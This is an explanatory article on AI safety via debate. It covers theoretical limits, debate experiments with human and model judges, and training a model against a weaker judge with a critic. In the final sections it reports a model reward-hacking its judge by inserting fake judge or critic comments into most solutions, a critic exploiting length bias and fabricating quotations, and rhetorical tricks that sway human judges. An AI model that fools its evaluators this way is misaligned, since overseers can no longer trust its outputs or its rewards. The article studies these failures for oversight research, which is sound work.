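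Arguments that an option is optimal are often as fragile as an argument can be. If Alice claims separately that each of the 76,904,685 choices of sites is no cheaper than network B, $\rho$ is 76,904,685. Some problems allow a much better argument, such as using multipliers to prove the depot's plan optimal from two premises. For other problems, the judge still depends on a challenger that can find a cheaper network if one exists.

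### Whether real systems can play well enough

The PSPACE theorem describes what happens when both sides of a debate play perfectly. In an online discussion of such theorems, a commenter argued that they don't establish that a real system trained by debate would be safe, because no real system can play perfectly. Perfect play would solve problems outside P, and in practice nobody can build machines that do that.

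The post's author agreed with most of this but didn't think it was necessarily bad news. It means researchers need guarantees that also hold for imperfect players. Another participant compared the theorems to proofs that a learning algorithm would eventually find the best strategy given unlimited resources. Nobody expects to have those resources, but such a proof is still a reason to prefer that algorithm to one that would fail even with unlimited resources.

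The objection applies to the original theorem. Prover-estimator debate and the method of Li and colleagues partly avoid it because they don't require Bob to be all-powerful. But they still need an honest Alice who can find a sturdy argument and solve its sub-problems.

Training may also fail to find a good strategy even when one exists. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that most theoretical work assumes the debaters already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters have to learn this from verdicts, one question at a time. The paper constructs cases in which debaters who try to defeat each other never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. On similar grounds, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a cooperative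 method in which the systems reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check.

Lechner and colleagues also show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes in learning. For every $d$ greater than 1, there are learning problems on which the best learner makes at most $d$ mistakes if the judge is always right, but every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to $d \times k$ if the judge is wrong $k$ times. The error rate in these debates may stay far above the rate of wrong verdicts, whereas in ordinary learning from labelled examples it can eventually fall to about the rate of wrong labels. The researchers constructed these problems as worst cases, so they don't show how much wrong verdicts harm typical training.

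### Early experiments

Irving and colleagues tried debate on images of handwritten digits. Two systems took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small program that had learned to recognise digits from a handful of pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Later researchers tested critics that only point out mistakes. William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries. Larger models were better critics, but their own output was also harder to criticise. Nat McAleese and colleagues found similar benefits for code in 2024, though the critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist.

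Most tests of full debate compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and usually has to argue for the wrong one half the time. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had skilled human debaters argue about a story that the judges couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they answered without help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks that year, including mathematics and programming. When model judges could see all the relevant information, debate didn't consistently beat letting them answer directly.

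Some of the early success therefore probably came from debaters quoting a text that the judge couldn't see. Consultancy is also easy to beat if the adviser has to defend an answer it would never have given.

### People as judges of AI debates

Two recent studies asked people for their opinion before and after they heard from AI systems. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Participants judged factual claims about the disease after three rounds of argument with GPT-4o. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters and collected 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technical topics. About half of their participants started with a false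 general belief about the topic. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

| Study and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Debate helped judges in both studies, but a single adviser didn't. In the COVID-19 study, judges who started with the right answer ended with the wrong one about half the time when the adviser argued against them. Debate's advantage over the adviser was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

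In the study by Carro and colleagues, the debate group happened to start well below 50%. Some of its improvement may be a drift back towards 50%, which would happen if many of the first answers were guesses. The final accuracy of 57.6% is still low for a choice between two statements. Combining the votes of several people who had read the same debate, and giving more weight to confident votes, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another afterwards didn't help.

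*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks can win debates. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used longer speeches, technical jargon, logical fallacies or a strategically placed first impression. On average, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show an effect for any single trick.

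Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one of six model judges, so the figure doesn't describe typical rhetoric. But a system trained to win debates would also keep whatever tricks work. However, the researchers didn't change the opponent's speeches when they added a trick, so the opponent had no chance to point it out, as it would be expected to do in a real debate.

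### Models as judges

Debate has worked less reliably with model judges. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be due to chance, and three other commercial models showed no clear change. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven models did no better than panels of three.

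In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated what makes the difference. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The judge heard from either the writer alone or both the writer and a critic, which was free to agree with the writer. This is a fairer test than most because neither model had to defend an answer it hadn't chosen.

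In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judges' scores by 14 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, it made no detectable difference. Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. A single critique brought most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

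Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at this. The judges in those pairings also checked much less after receiving the critic's output, and treated its view as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic.

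### Training with a critic

In all these experiments, the judge evaluated finished debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a judge's verdicts to train a model, which gives the model a chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether each answer was right. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

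Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by adding fake comments from the judge or a critic to its solutions. Less than a third of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of solutions. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

The researchers then trained the same model to play the critic as well, with a reward for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers, and it stayed near its peak as training continued. That stability matters more than the two extra points to developers who don't know the right answers, because they can't tell when to stop training.

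The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also makes it harder to explain a subtle mistake. They think that without restrictions like this, training by debate will usually teach systems to exploit the judge. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped in that case, but it had made no difference with the stronger judge or in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

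They also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side, with no critic, and asking which was better. The model learned to fool the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

In a separate test, the researchers gave the critic the right answers during training. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.
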